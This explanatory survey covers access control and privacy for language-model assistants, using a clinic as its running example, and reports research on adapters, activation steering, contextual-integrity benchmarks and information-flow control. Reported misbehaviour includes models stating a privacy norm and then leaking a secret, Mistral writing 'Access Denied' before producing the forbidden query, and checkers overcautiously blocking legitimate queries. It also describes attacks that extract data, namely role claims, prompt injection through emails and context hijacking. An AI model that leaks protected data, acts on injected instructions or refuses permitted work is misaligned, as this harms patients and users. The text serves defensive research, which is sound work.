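Many people are allowed to use more than one data set. If each of ten data sets is either open or closed to a user, there are 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 possible permission sets, excluding the empty one. Training a separate model for each would be impractical. Every data set would also appear in 512 of the models, so deleting one record could mean retraining all 512. Ten adapters, one for each data set, cover the same 1,023 cases if the system can combine them on demand.

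Combining the adapters has turned out to be the weak point. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three methods. *Activate* switches on all the permitted adapters and averages their outputs inside the model. *Merge* combines the adapters' weights into one new adapter in advance. *Union* trains a new adapter on the pooled data for each combination a user needs, which brings back the counting problem. All three satisfy the formal definition, but they differ greatly in usefulness. The table gives the utility gap for Llama-3.1-8B, measured by word-for-word accuracy, when the user may access two domains.

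| Collection | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| GPQA, hard science questions | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| WMDP, questions on hazardous knowledge | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| RCV1, news stories | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The gaps under Activate and Merge are small because the permitted adapters interfere with one another, so authorised users benefit less from them, and not because forbidden data leaked. With more than two domains, Activate performed very badly and Merge overtook it, though Merge also got worse with each added domain. These results show a flaw in using the utility gap for audits. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that a gap above 0.2 in accuracy is enough to infer that access control is working, but several of these systems would fail that test even though no forbidden adapter was active. This is why the researchers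 prefer the distinguishability index.

Fleshman and colleagues ran into the same interference. For three of their four models, averaging the two best-ranked adapters gave worse perplexity than withholding the right adapter, even though the right one was among those two more than 80% of the time. A user with more permissions could therefore get worse answers than a user with fewer. Using only the top-ranked adapter worked much better, but the ranking program picked the wrong one in 19–31% of cases, and a single adapter isn't enough for a question that depends on two data sets.

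One hypothesis is that adapters interfere because they push the weights in overlapping directions. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tested it by comparing ordinary averaging with a method that averages the directions and sizes of the changes separately. The two methods were almost equally accurate on SimpleQA, so the researchers concluded that the interference arises in the model's later, non-linear processing. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy after merging was about 0.5% for Llama and 1.2% for Mistral, and it is hardly possible to tell which method is better when both fail on nearly every question. The experiment does confirm that merging can destroy most of what adapters contribute, since single adapters reached 12% on three of the same subjects.

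For many organisations, the problem is also smaller than the counting argument implies. The number of combinations in use can't exceed the number of different permission profiles among the staff, and Jayaraman and colleagues expect it to be far below the theoretical limit. The clinic in the running example has four profiles. The nurse, the clerk and the researcher each need one data set, and only the doctor needs several, so the clinic could train a single pooled adapter for doctors and avoid merging.

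### Lost learning and finer permissions

Dividing the data also gives each adapter less to learn from. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici) notes that training a separate model for each access level may produce poor models for this reason. The loss is greatest for knowledge that depends on several data sets. For example, an adapter trained only on diagnoses and another trained only on bills may both miss that a certain diagnosis often leads to a certain billing error.

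DOMBA trains two models on data from different access levels and combines their predictions with an average that stays close to the lower value, such as the harmonic mean. Suppose the next word would reveal a patient's diagnosis. The model trained on that patient's record gives the word a probability of 0.9, and the other model gives it 0.001. An ordinary average would be about 0.45, but the harmonic mean is about 0.002, so the word becomes very unlikely. If both models give a common medical phrase a probability of 0.9, it stays at 0.9, so the combined model keeps general knowledge that both models learned. This is suppression, since the restricted record still shapes one of the active models, but the averaging imposes the limit without relying on either model to have learned to withhold the diagnosis.

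Permissions that differ from record to record within a data set are a bigger obstacle. The clinic's table gives every nurse access to diagnoses, but a real clinic might open each patient's record only to that patient's care team. Under Jayaraman and colleagues' definition, records that require different credentials belong to different domains, so 5,000 patients with different teams would need 5,000 adapters. Most would train on a few pages of text, too little to teach a model anything that retrieval couldn't supply. The mental-health notes have the same problem if each therapist may open only their own.

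Changing the rules also takes more work. Removing a nurse's access to a whole adapter takes one edit to a table, but if a doctor decides that one document in the diagnosis collection is too sensitive for nurses, the clinic has to retrain the diagnosis adapter and every combined adapter built from it. With a gate, the clinic would only have to change the document's permission.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) offers a partial answer. Its system, LOCKET, trains an adapter for each access policy. One adapter might reveal a record in full, another might mask personal details, and a third might use differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the output. A key token in the request selects the adapter. The clinic could use one adapter for doctors and a masked one for researchers, both based on the same files. The masked adapter would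 count as isolation only if the clinic removed the personal details before training it. The method works for a handful of policies but doesn't help with 5,000 care teams.

### One model that releases knowledge with a key

Another approach keeps all the knowledge in one set of weights and trains the model to release some of it only to authorised users. In *SudoLM* (2025), the best-known example, authorised users include a secret key in their prompts. Training rewards the model for answering privileged questions when the key is present and for refusing them when it is absent. The model answers other questions normally with or without the key.

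This avoids the trouble with adapters, because the model learns from all the data together and there is nothing to merge. But the protected knowledge is always in the active weights. In an adapter system, a program checks credentials against a table before the model runs. Here, the model's response to the key is learned, and training can make the correct response more likely but can't guarantee it. A single key also divides users into only two groups, and anyone who obtains the key gets privileged access.

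Other approaches train the model to respond to a stated role or permission. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) has the model reason, as part of producing its answer, about whether the user is authorised. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) compared models that only classify a request as permitted or forbidden with models that also write the answer. The models that wrote answers were about 5–10 percentage points less accurate at access control and refused more requests they should have granted. This gives some support to making the access decision separately from writing the answer.

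### Steering the model's activations

Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and adjust the activations while the model generates its answer. Zhang and colleagues, who found that activations cluster by permission, use those clusters to steer the model in a method called Activation-space Anchored Access Control (AAAC).

Beforehand, an engineer runs sample questions under each permission and averages the activations in a few middle layers. The average for permission p is its anchor, c_p. When a user asks a question, the program measures how far the model's activations, h, are from the anchor for that user's permission. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the model refuses. In between, the program adds

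v = α(c_p − h) − β Σ(c_j − h)

where the sum covers the anchors of permissions that the user lacks. The first term pulls the activations towards the permitted anchor, and the second pushes them away from the others. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02. In one dimension, with the permitted anchor at 0, a forbidden one at 10 and the current activation at 4, v is 0.6 × (−4) − 0.02 × 6 = −2.52, which moves the activation from 4 to 1.48.

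The tests of AAAC used 11,000 synthetic questions for five departments of an invented company and three models, Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B. The violation rate counts terms that are off limits to the user's department. It was 2.5–4.7% with no permission rules, 1.8–3.3% with written rules in the prompt, and 0.5–0.9% with AAAC. The reported reduction of up to 86.5% is therefore a drop of only a few percentage points.

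AAAC made more difference when attackers claimed a role they didn't have. These attacks succeeded about 90% of the time without rules, 28–31% with written rules and 8–10% with AAAC, though answers took 10–25% longer with AAAC. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 9% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 61% of the time.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, train the adjustment instead of calculating it from averages. They noticed that changes of permission move the activations mostly along a few directions. In Llama3.1-8B, 17 of 4,096 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation. Their program therefore projects the activations h onto 32 learned directions, z = Rh, and applies a small transformation for the user's permission level k:

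z′ = W_k z + b_k

It then adds half of the resulting change back to the activations, h′ = h + 0.5 Rᵀ(z′ − z), and the model continues its computation from h′. Each new permission level needs only 32² + 32 = 1,056 extra numbers, so fine distinctions between levels require far fewer extra numbers than they do with adapters.

The test used about 16,000 hospital documents, with four staff roles and four permission levels. For a medical record, the lowest level allows a general statement. The next adds age, sex and symptoms, the third adds the patient's name, and the highest allows everything. Sun and colleagues count a leak whenever an answer contains text from a forbidden field. They measure usefulness with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when an answer omits permitted facts or includes wrong ones.

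| Method | Leakage, Llama3.1-8B | F1, Llama3.1-8B | Leakage, Qwen2.5-7B | F1, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 |
| PERMIT, the better of two versions | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

PERMIT leaked far less than written rules on both models and kept more of the permitted information than ControlNet. Under prompt injection, its leakage on Llama was 1.0%, compared with 14.0% for written rules. Where PERMIT showed no leaks, the true rate could still be about 1%, because each permission level had about 300 test questions. The test also counted leaks by matching text, so it might miss paraphrases, such as describing a 35-year-old patient as "in her mid-thirties."

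Neither experiment tested whether steering can hide what a model learned in training. PERMIT's protected records were in the prompt, so a program could have masked the name, telephone number and address before the model received them. AAAC left the base models' weights unchanged, and those models had never trained on the invented company's data. The results are encouraging for a clinic that has fine-tuned a model on therapy notes, but they are only indirect evidence that steering could hide those notes.

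Steering may still be useful even with a gate in place. A doctor's free-text letter can mix details a nurse needs with others the nurse shouldn't see, and no simple mask will separate them. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend using PERMIT alongside existing access controls, not instead of them.

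## The case for teaching the model what to withhold

An assistant can disclose too much even when everyone's permissions are correct. Suppose the doctor asks it to write to a physiotherapist outside the clinic about the patient's back pain. The doctor's summary of the last visit, a page of free text in the main record, mentions that a new antidepressant makes the patient dizzy, that the patient has fallen twice, and that their marriage is breaking up. The doctor may read all of this, so a gate passes the whole page to the assistant. The physiotherapist needs to know about the dizziness and the falls, but not about the marriage.

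The gate could check the recipient's permissions, but the physiotherapist isn't on any of the clinic's access lists. Withholding the whole page would also leave out the falls, which could get the patient hurt. A knowledge graph could store the facts separately, but somebody would still have to decide in advance which facts each kind of recipient should get for each kind of task. For a letter to a couples counsellor, the right choice would be almost the reverse. Supporters of this view therefore want the assistant to choose which facts to include when it writes the letter, as a good medical secretary would.

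Some researchers give the model the user's role and a set of written rules and expect it to refuse accordingly, while others expect it to follow unwritten norms.

### Refusing by role

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of written rules. They used Spider and BIRD, two public collections of tasks in which a model turns a plain English question into a database query. They gave each database four roles, from one that could read everything to one that could read only a few harmless tables, and wrote the permissions as PostgreSQL rules. A program then worked out the correct decision for about 55,000 queries, permitting a query if the role's tables and columns could answer the question and denying it otherwise.

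The study compared three designs. In the one-step design, a model reads the rules and the question, then either writes the query or refuses. In the two-step design, one model writes the query without considering permissions, and a second model checks it against the rules. The prompts for these two designs contained no worked examples. The third design uses a model fine-tuned on Spider questions paired with the correct decisions. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a model refuses permitted questions or answers forbidden ones.

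| Model | Spider, one step | Spider, with checker | Spider, fine-tuned | BIRD, one step | BIRD, with checker | BIRD, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | – | 0.70 | 0.85 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 0.83 | 0.88 | – | 0.76 | 0.85 | – |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The checker helped every model and also improved the permitted answers. With it, GPT-4o-mini's queries on Spider returned the right result 68% of the time instead of 42%. But the scores in the checker columns are so similar largely because GPT-4o-mini did the checking in every case. When Llama or Mistral did it, the Spider scores were only 0.66–0.69. Fine-tuning gave the best result on Spider but carried over poorly to BIRD, whose databases the models had not trained on. A clinic that fine-tuned a model on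 its current rules would have to retest it whenever the rules changed.

The two-step design made much less accurate decisions when policies were long. On BIRD, its score fell from 0.90 with policies averaging about 2,700 characters to 0.69 with policies averaging about 22,700. Klisura and colleagues also report that leakage rose from 5.5% to 33%, which is hard to reconcile with the 97% recall they report for the long policies. If recall is the share of forbidden queries refused, at most 3% of them could have leaked. The figures are consistent only if the 33% counts wrongful refusals or the recall figure describes permitted queries.

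Some of the errors were odd. Mistral sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query anyway.

These experiments don't make a strong case for letting a model enforce such rules, because PostgreSQL could enforce them without error. They mainly show how well models follow rules that have a clear right answer. Klisura and colleagues also ran a smaller test on OrgAccess, a set of requests from employees of an invented organisation. This test is closer to the physiotherapist's letter, because the right response can be to grant part of a request. GPT-4o-mini's F1 score for recognising those cases was 0.03 on the easy questions, and 0.12 with a checker. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so current models may do much better. Still, this view depends on models handling partial disclosure well, and that was where GPT-4o-mini did worst.

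### Norms that nobody has written down

Most of what a medical secretary knows about discretion isn't written in any policy. Researchers first tested whether language models had learned discretion from ordinary text. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim et al., 2023) introduced ConfAIde, a benchmark with four levels of difficulty. At the first level, the model rates how sensitive a type of information is, such as a person's health. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.86. At the third level, one person tells another a secret, and the second person later has a reason to reveal it to someone else. The correlation at this level fell to 0.10.

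The fourth level resembles office work. Three colleagues discuss a secret about a fourth, such as her health problems or a surprise party for her, and also mention something everybody needs to know, such as a deadline. The fourth then joins, and the model has to summarise the meeting for all four. Despite instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 included the secret in 39% of summaries and ChatGPT in 57%. The test used only 20 transcripts, but the models summarised each one ten times, and GPT-4 leaked the secret at least once for 80% of them.

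Telling the models to think step by step did not help. GPT-4's leak rate went from 39% to 40%, and it left out the public information twice as often. Mireshghallah and colleagues read ChatGPT's reasoning in failed cases from the third level and found that in about half of them, it acknowledged the need for privacy and then revealed the secret.

PrivacyLens, a benchmark by Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), measured this gap between knowing a norm and following it. They collected 493 flows of information that break a privacy norm and described each by the five parameters of contextual integrity. They expanded each one into a story and then into a record of an agent's work, including the emails and calendar entries it had read. The model being tested writes the agent's final message. In one case, an agent helps John email his manager, and John's calendar shows lunch with a recruiter. Shao and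 colleagues note that the same fact would be fine to mention if it came from the transcript of a meeting the manager had attended.

Claude 3 Sonnet answered correctly 99.8% of the time when asked directly whether such a disclosure was acceptable, but it leaked the information in 38% of the messages it wrote. GPT-4 answered 98% of the questions correctly and leaked in 26% of messages. Larger models were better at answering the questions but no better at writing the messages. An organisation therefore can't test an assistant's discretion by asking it about privacy. The cases were designed to invite leaks, so these rates don't measure how often an assistant leaks in ordinary use.

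### Reasoning through the five parameters

If a model knows the norm but doesn't apply it, a prompt might make it do so. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, found that models writing PrivacyLens messages rarely thought about privacy at all, even when the prompt told them to be discreet. Their reasoning was about finishing the task. The researchers' remedy, PrivacyChecker, is a prompt that has the model take three steps:

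1. List every flow of information that the message could involve, with its five parameters.
2. Decide whether each flow is appropriate, and give a reason.
3. Write the message using only the approved flows.

For the letter to the physiotherapist, the second step might produce these judgements:

| Fact in the visit summary | Share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new medicine causes dizziness | Yes | It affects which exercises are safe |
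| The patient has fallen twice | Yes | It affects which exercises are safe |
| The medicine is an antidepressant | Doubtful | The side effect matters more than what the medicine is for |
| The marriage is breaking up | No | The patient said it in confidence, and it has no bearing on the back pain |

PrivacyChecker reduced GPT-4o's leakage on PrivacyLens from 33.1% to 8.3%, but its helpfulness also fell, from 2.69 to 2.45 on a 0-to-3 scale. DeepSeek-R1's leakage fell from 36.1% to 7.3%. The improvement depended partly on making the model write down its judgements. Without this, leakage rose from 8.3% to 11.4% for GPT-4o and from 15.9% to 30.6% for the smaller Qwen3-14B. The general instruction to think step by step may have failed on ConfAIde because it didn't tell the model to consider each disclosure separately.

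Wang and colleagues examined the 36 leaks that remained with DeepSeek-R1. In 18 of them, the model had judged a bad information flow acceptable, and in three it had missed the flow. In another 11, it had correctly decided to withhold the information but then included it anyway. A program could prevent many of these 11 leaks by removing the rejected facts before the model writes the message.

The prompt also reduced leaks when agents used real email and note-taking tools. According to Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, OpenAI's o3 leaked in 24.3% of live cases with two tools when told only to be discreet, and in 6.7% with PrivacyChecker. With three tools, the rates were 28.6% and 16.7%, so the prompt helped less when the work was more complicated.

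### Rewarding the right omissions

Prompting a model to withhold information works only if the prompt is included every time and the model follows it. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to try to train the model to judge for itself what to withhold. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

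Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, describes the method in detail. GPT-4 wrote 729 examples, of which 590 were for training. Each one contains a task, such as booking an appointment, and a mixture of facts about the user. Some of the facts are necessary for the task and others are inappropriate to share, but the model doesn't see which are which. It first reasons about each fact and then writes its message. If A is the set of keywords for the necessary facts and D the set for the inappropriate ones, the reward is

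R = (share of A that appears in the message) − (share of D that appears in the message)

A response in the wrong format scores −1. Suppose four facts are necessary for the physiotherapist's letter (the patient's name, the back pain, the dizziness and the falls) and two are inappropriate (the marriage and the name of the antidepressant). A letter with only the four necessary facts scores 1. A letter with all six scores 4/4 − 2/2 = 0, and so does an empty letter, so the model can't do well by always sharing or always refusing.

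The reward can also give the same score to errors that a doctor might not consider equally bad. A letter that includes all four necessary facts but also mentions the marriage scores 4/4 − 1/2 = 0.5. A letter that leaves out the dizziness and the falls but mentions neither the marriage nor the antidepressant also scores 0.5, although the omissions could lead to an injury. Developers can change the weights, but they have to decide how many omissions are as bad as one leak.

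On 73 test examples of the same kind, the share of Mistral 7B's messages that included every necessary fact and no inappropriate ones rose from 24.5% to 73.4%. The more important test is PrivacyLens, whose cases are longer and involve tools. In Microsoft's published figures, "reasoning prompt" means an instruction, similar to PrivacyChecker, to consider each fact before writing.

| Model | Leakage: original | Leakage: reasoning prompt | Leakage: trained | Helpfulness: original | Helpfulness: reasoning prompt | Helpfulness: trained |
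|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

Training reduced leakage by about a third in three of the four models, with almost no loss of helpfulness. That is impressive for 590 synthetic examples. Llama's leakage did not change, but it was already low, perhaps because the model completed few of the tasks. After training, Llama still leaked in roughly a fifth of cases and the other three models in roughly a third, so none of them is ready to write a clinic's letters unsupervised.

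Part of the problem is that the reward relies on keyword matching, so a letter saying that the patient is "going through a separation" would pass a check for the word "marriage". Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is coarse, and two later projects try to improve on it. *It Takes Two* (2026) argues that a single score doesn't show the model which facts to keep and which to leave out. It has the model explain why each fact should or shouldn't appear, then uses the explanations to create two teachers from the model itself, one for completing the task and one for withholding. Training favours wording to which both teachers assign a high probability. In tests across several models, this method outperformed Lan and colleagues' method.

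*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) replaced the keywords with human judgement. In the study, 599 people compared pairs of messages written by AI agents, marked leaks and omissions, and explained their choices. During training, a second model reads these comments before scoring new messages for the same task. Small models trained this way followed people's privacy norms more closely. But any two annotators agreed only 78% of the time on whether a message leaked. This limits how well any model can do, because training can't give it a correct answer if reasonable people disagree about whether to mention the antidepressant.

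### Choosing the data before the conversation

Outsiders who talk to an assistant can also give it false reasons to share data. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) call this context hijacking in *AirGapAgent*. In their example, an agent is booking a restaurant table when the restaurant claims that aliens are invading and that it needs the user's private data to save the Earth. Better judgement is only a partial defence, because sharing medical details is sometimes right, and an attacker only has to describe such a situation convincingly.

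AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. The first, called the minimiser, reads the user's task t and all the user's data U, and selects the part that the task needs:

U_min = M(t, U)

The second model talks to the outsider and has access only to U_min. The outsider's message isn't an input to M, so nothing the outsider writes can add to the selection. If the outsider asks for something else, the agent can pass the request to the user, who decides.

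The clinic could run the minimiser on the visit summary with the task "refer the patient for back pain". If the physiotherapist's booking system then requested the patient's full history "for insurance reasons", the second model would have no further data to share.

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design on 20 invented people, each with 26 personal details, and eight tasks such as booking a table or a doctor's appointment. They measured privacy as the share of inappropriate details the agent withheld, and usefulness as the share of appropriate details it gave.

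| Agent | Privacy, ordinary questions | Privacy, hijacking | Usefulness, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, one model | 94.4% | 45.2% | 98.9% |
| Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4, one model | 93.8% | 31.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4, AirGapAgent | 97.0% | 86.8% | 78.9% |

These results are for the easier details and tasks, with multiple-choice answers. Gemini also labeled what was appropriate to share, which probably raises its own scores. When Gemini answered in its own words on the full set, AirGapAgent's privacy score under attack was 84%, still far above the single model's 31%.

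The minimiser works by judgement, and Bagdasarian and colleagues say it has no formal guarantee. If it wrongly selects the marriage, an outsider may be able to extract that detail. The minimiser also needs an accurate statement of the task. Vague descriptions weaken privacy here, as vague purposes do in privacy law. When the researchers replaced the specific task with a broad area such as "health care", privacy on ordinary questions fell from 97% to 69%.

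### The cost of withholding too much

Every method here can also leave out something the recipient needs. The minimiser made Gemini about ten percentage points less useful, and the reasoning prompt reduced Mistral's helpfulness by a third. On ConfAIde, when GPT-4 wrote a list of tasks for the colleague who had joined late, it omitted the public information 76% of the time. In the database experiments, Llama and Mistral blocked many legitimate queries when used as checkers. On CIMemories, a newer benchmark, privacy prompts led models to share "everything or nothing", according to an abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026).

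In a clinic, saying too little can be unsafe. A letter that leaves out the falls fails as much as one that mentions the marriage, and the failure is harder to notice because the physiotherapist doesn't know what is missing. Leakage rates should therefore always be reported with a measure of omissions. Wang et al. and Lan both report leakage only among helpful messages, so that a model gets no credit for avoiding leaks by writing nothing useful.

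### A disposition is not a guarantee

Bhatt and colleagues, who reject probabilistic defences, would object that training makes a model more likely to withhold data but does not guarantee that it will. Later training can also weaken what the model has learned. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that this can happen when a model is fine-tuned on harmless office tasks to be more helpful. The researchers trained identical models on two sets of data that differed in how freely the assistant accessed information, then tested them on different kinds of tasks. A clinic that had taught its assistant discretion might partly undo this by fine-tuning it to write better discharge summaries, so the clinic would need to repeat its privacy tests after every round of training.

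Supporters mostly accept that they can't offer a guarantee, but say they are not proposing to remove the gates. Lan says the training could complement defences such as AirGapAgent. *PrivAct* (2026), which trains teams of agents to protect privacy without outside enforcement, still calls for other safeguards. Klisura and colleagues recommend combining a model's judgement with structured access rules.

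This reply works well for the doctor's letter to the physiotherapist. The gate limits the assistant to what the doctor may read, but it has no rule for what the letter should include. The model's judgement, though fallible, is then the only check on the letter's contents unless the doctor reads the draft before it goes out. The reply is much weaker for written rules about who may read which table, because a gate can enforce those.

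## The case for labels that follow data after it is read

A gate checks a record when an agent asks to read it. It can't control what the agent does next, such as combining the record with others, saving a summary or sending an email. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and copies the label to anything the agent derives from it. Ordinary software then checks the label before anything leaves the system. Lahjouji and Colaco found that this was the only safeguard in their survey that covers both leaks from combining permitted items and leaks that build up over several sessions.

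### Purposes attached to data

People were attaching rules to data before language models existed. Agrawal and colleagues proposed Hippocratic databases in 2002. These databases tag data at collection with its allowed purposes and filter each query against the tags, as Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) explain in *Share No More Than the Request Requires*. Byun and Li later formalised purpose-based access control and arranged purposes in a hierarchy. If the clinic places "medication review" under "treatment", any data allowed for treatment is also allowed for medication reviews.

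The clinic could tag the mental-health note {treatment} and the diagnosis {treatment, research}. A doctor who declares research as the purpose would get the diagnosis but not the note. With these tags and a check on the user, the clinic can express the legal rule L(u, d, p).

But the database filters only the query. Suppose the doctor's agent fetches the note for treatment and later copies a sentence from it into a spreadsheet for a study. The database has already finished its check, so the tag would have to stay attached to the copied sentence.

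### How labels combine

A confidentiality label can simply be the set of people who may read an item. If an agent derives z from x and y, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Liu applied the same intersection rule to an agent's memory. Information-flow control applies it at every step, including when data leaves the system. An agent may send an item only if every recipient is among the item's permitted readers.

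Suppose the doctor asks the agent to summarise a visit and email the clerk whatever is needed for the bill.

| Step | Who may read the result |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the billing code | Doctor, clerk |
| It reads the mental-health note | Doctor |
| It writes a summary using both | {doctor, clerk} ∩ {doctor} = {doctor} |
| It tries to email the summary to the clerk | The clerk is not in {doctor}, so the software blocks the email |

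The software would block the email even if the agent had left everything about therapy out of the summary, because it doesn't examine the summary's wording and can't determine which parts of the input influenced the model's output.

Many systems also label data as trusted or untrusted. An email from outside the clinic is untrusted, and so is anything the agent writes after reading it, because the email may contain instructions meant to take over the agent. Malicious emails caused Microsoft's Copilot assistants to leak data in 2026, which shows why outgoing data should be checked even when the agent was allowed to read it.

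### FIDES and CaMeL

The best-known system of this kind is FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the agent's current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, for example to forward an email, without reading the contents, so the label on its context does not become more restrictive.

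Sometimes the agent needs to know what the variable contains. FIDES can give the contents to a second, isolated model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little for a useful malicious instruction, so a policy can accept it where it would reject free text. The main model can also read the whole variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label.

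The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, prevents the agent from copying secret data directly to a place where an outsider can read it, but does not prevent outsiders from inferring secrets from the agent's actions. For example, if the agent books a double appointment whenever a note mentions a crisis, anyone who can see the calendar learns something about the note. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee impractical because it would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret.

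They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and ran every task both normally and with malicious instructions hidden in the data. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks. No attack succeeded against any agent that checked labels. The checks made ordinary work harder, as these completion rates without attacks show:

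| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovered part of the loss in every area except travel, where GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

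The zero result depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues knew which data fields the benchmark's attackers use and marked them all as untrusted, which a clinic couldn't do in advance. The benchmark is also dated. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) left it out of their tests because current leading models resist its attacks without any defence.

CaMeL, from Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is stricter. A model turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python. A program then runs the plan and checks each tool call against rules about where the call's data came from, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). An isolated model without tools handles untrusted text. The main security guarantee is that nothing in that text can change the plan. The clinic would still have to write the rules that keep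 the note from the clerk, because CaMeL doesn't check data flows at all unless it is given rules, as *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out.

Because CaMeL's plan is fixed, it can't choose its next step based on what a tool returns. For example, it can't read a referral letter and then decide whether to book a scan or reply with a question. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

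They also argue that this comparison is unfair because the undefended agent gets credit for actions that a careful organisation would make a person approve, while the defended agent has to finish without help. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but lets the model see the labels and rules so it can plan around them. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES with no human help, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals.

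These tests mainly concern outside attackers. Kolluri and colleagues' rule lets an agent send data if the recipients may read it *or* if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send. In the clinic, the doctor's request and the clinic's own records are all trusted, so the rule would let the summary in the example reach the clerk. To prevent this, the clinic would have to require the agent to check every time that the recipients may read the data.

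### Checking everything that goes out

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) deals more directly with confidentiality. It tests personal agents against people who try to talk them into disclosing someone else's data. Its system, FLOWSEAL, gets each record's owner and permitted recipients from the system that stores the record, and tracks which records the agent has read. A program outside the model intercepts every attempt to write or share data. It allows messages to approved recipients and blocks messages to banned ones. For anyone else, a separate model checks whether the message reveals anything from the protected records. That model receives only the records and the proposed message, so the person seeking the data can't argue with it.

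Three new kinds of manipulation extracted 44–76% of the sensitive items from an agent prompted to verify identity and consent. With FLOWSEAL, they extracted 0.5–2.3%. The agent using FLOWSEAL completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, close to the 75.9% achieved with the best prompt-based defence, and a run took about 37% longer than with no defence. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, one of the manipulations extracted 34.7% of items from an agent using the PrivacyChecker prompt and none from an agent using FLOWSEAL.

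Shim and colleagues also removed parts of the system, using one of the three manipulations.

| Version | Items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No interception | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always blocks | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checker always allows | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The last two rows show how much depends on the checker. Labels alone would have stopped all the useful work, and releasing the harmless messages required a model's judgement. The proof of confidentiality therefore excludes errors by the checker. FLOWSEAL guarantees that the check takes place, regardless of how the agent has understood the request.

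It was also overcautious. When the data's owner was willing to consent, the agent delivered the requested information in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61–86% under the other defences. This was largely because the agent asked for consent less often.

### What an agent may keep

An agent often has to read more than it needs to remember. If the clerk asks whether a patient has an appointment on Friday, the agent may open a calendar entry that also names the therapist and the reason for the visit. The agent should answer "yes" and save nothing else from the entry in its notes. *Purpose IR*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), separates the authority to use data as evidence from the authority to release it.

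A small language model reads only the user's request and proposes what the task needs. A compiler with fixed rules turns the proposal into a short program that specifies which facts the agent may extract, how it may combine them and which results it may save. Later steps can use the extracted values but can't reopen the source. If P is the program, and two sets of observations O₁ and O₂ give the same values for every fact that P uses in its outputs, then

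saved facts(P, O₁) = saved facts(P, O₂)

A Friday therapy session and a Friday flu jab would therefore leave the same "yes" in memory.

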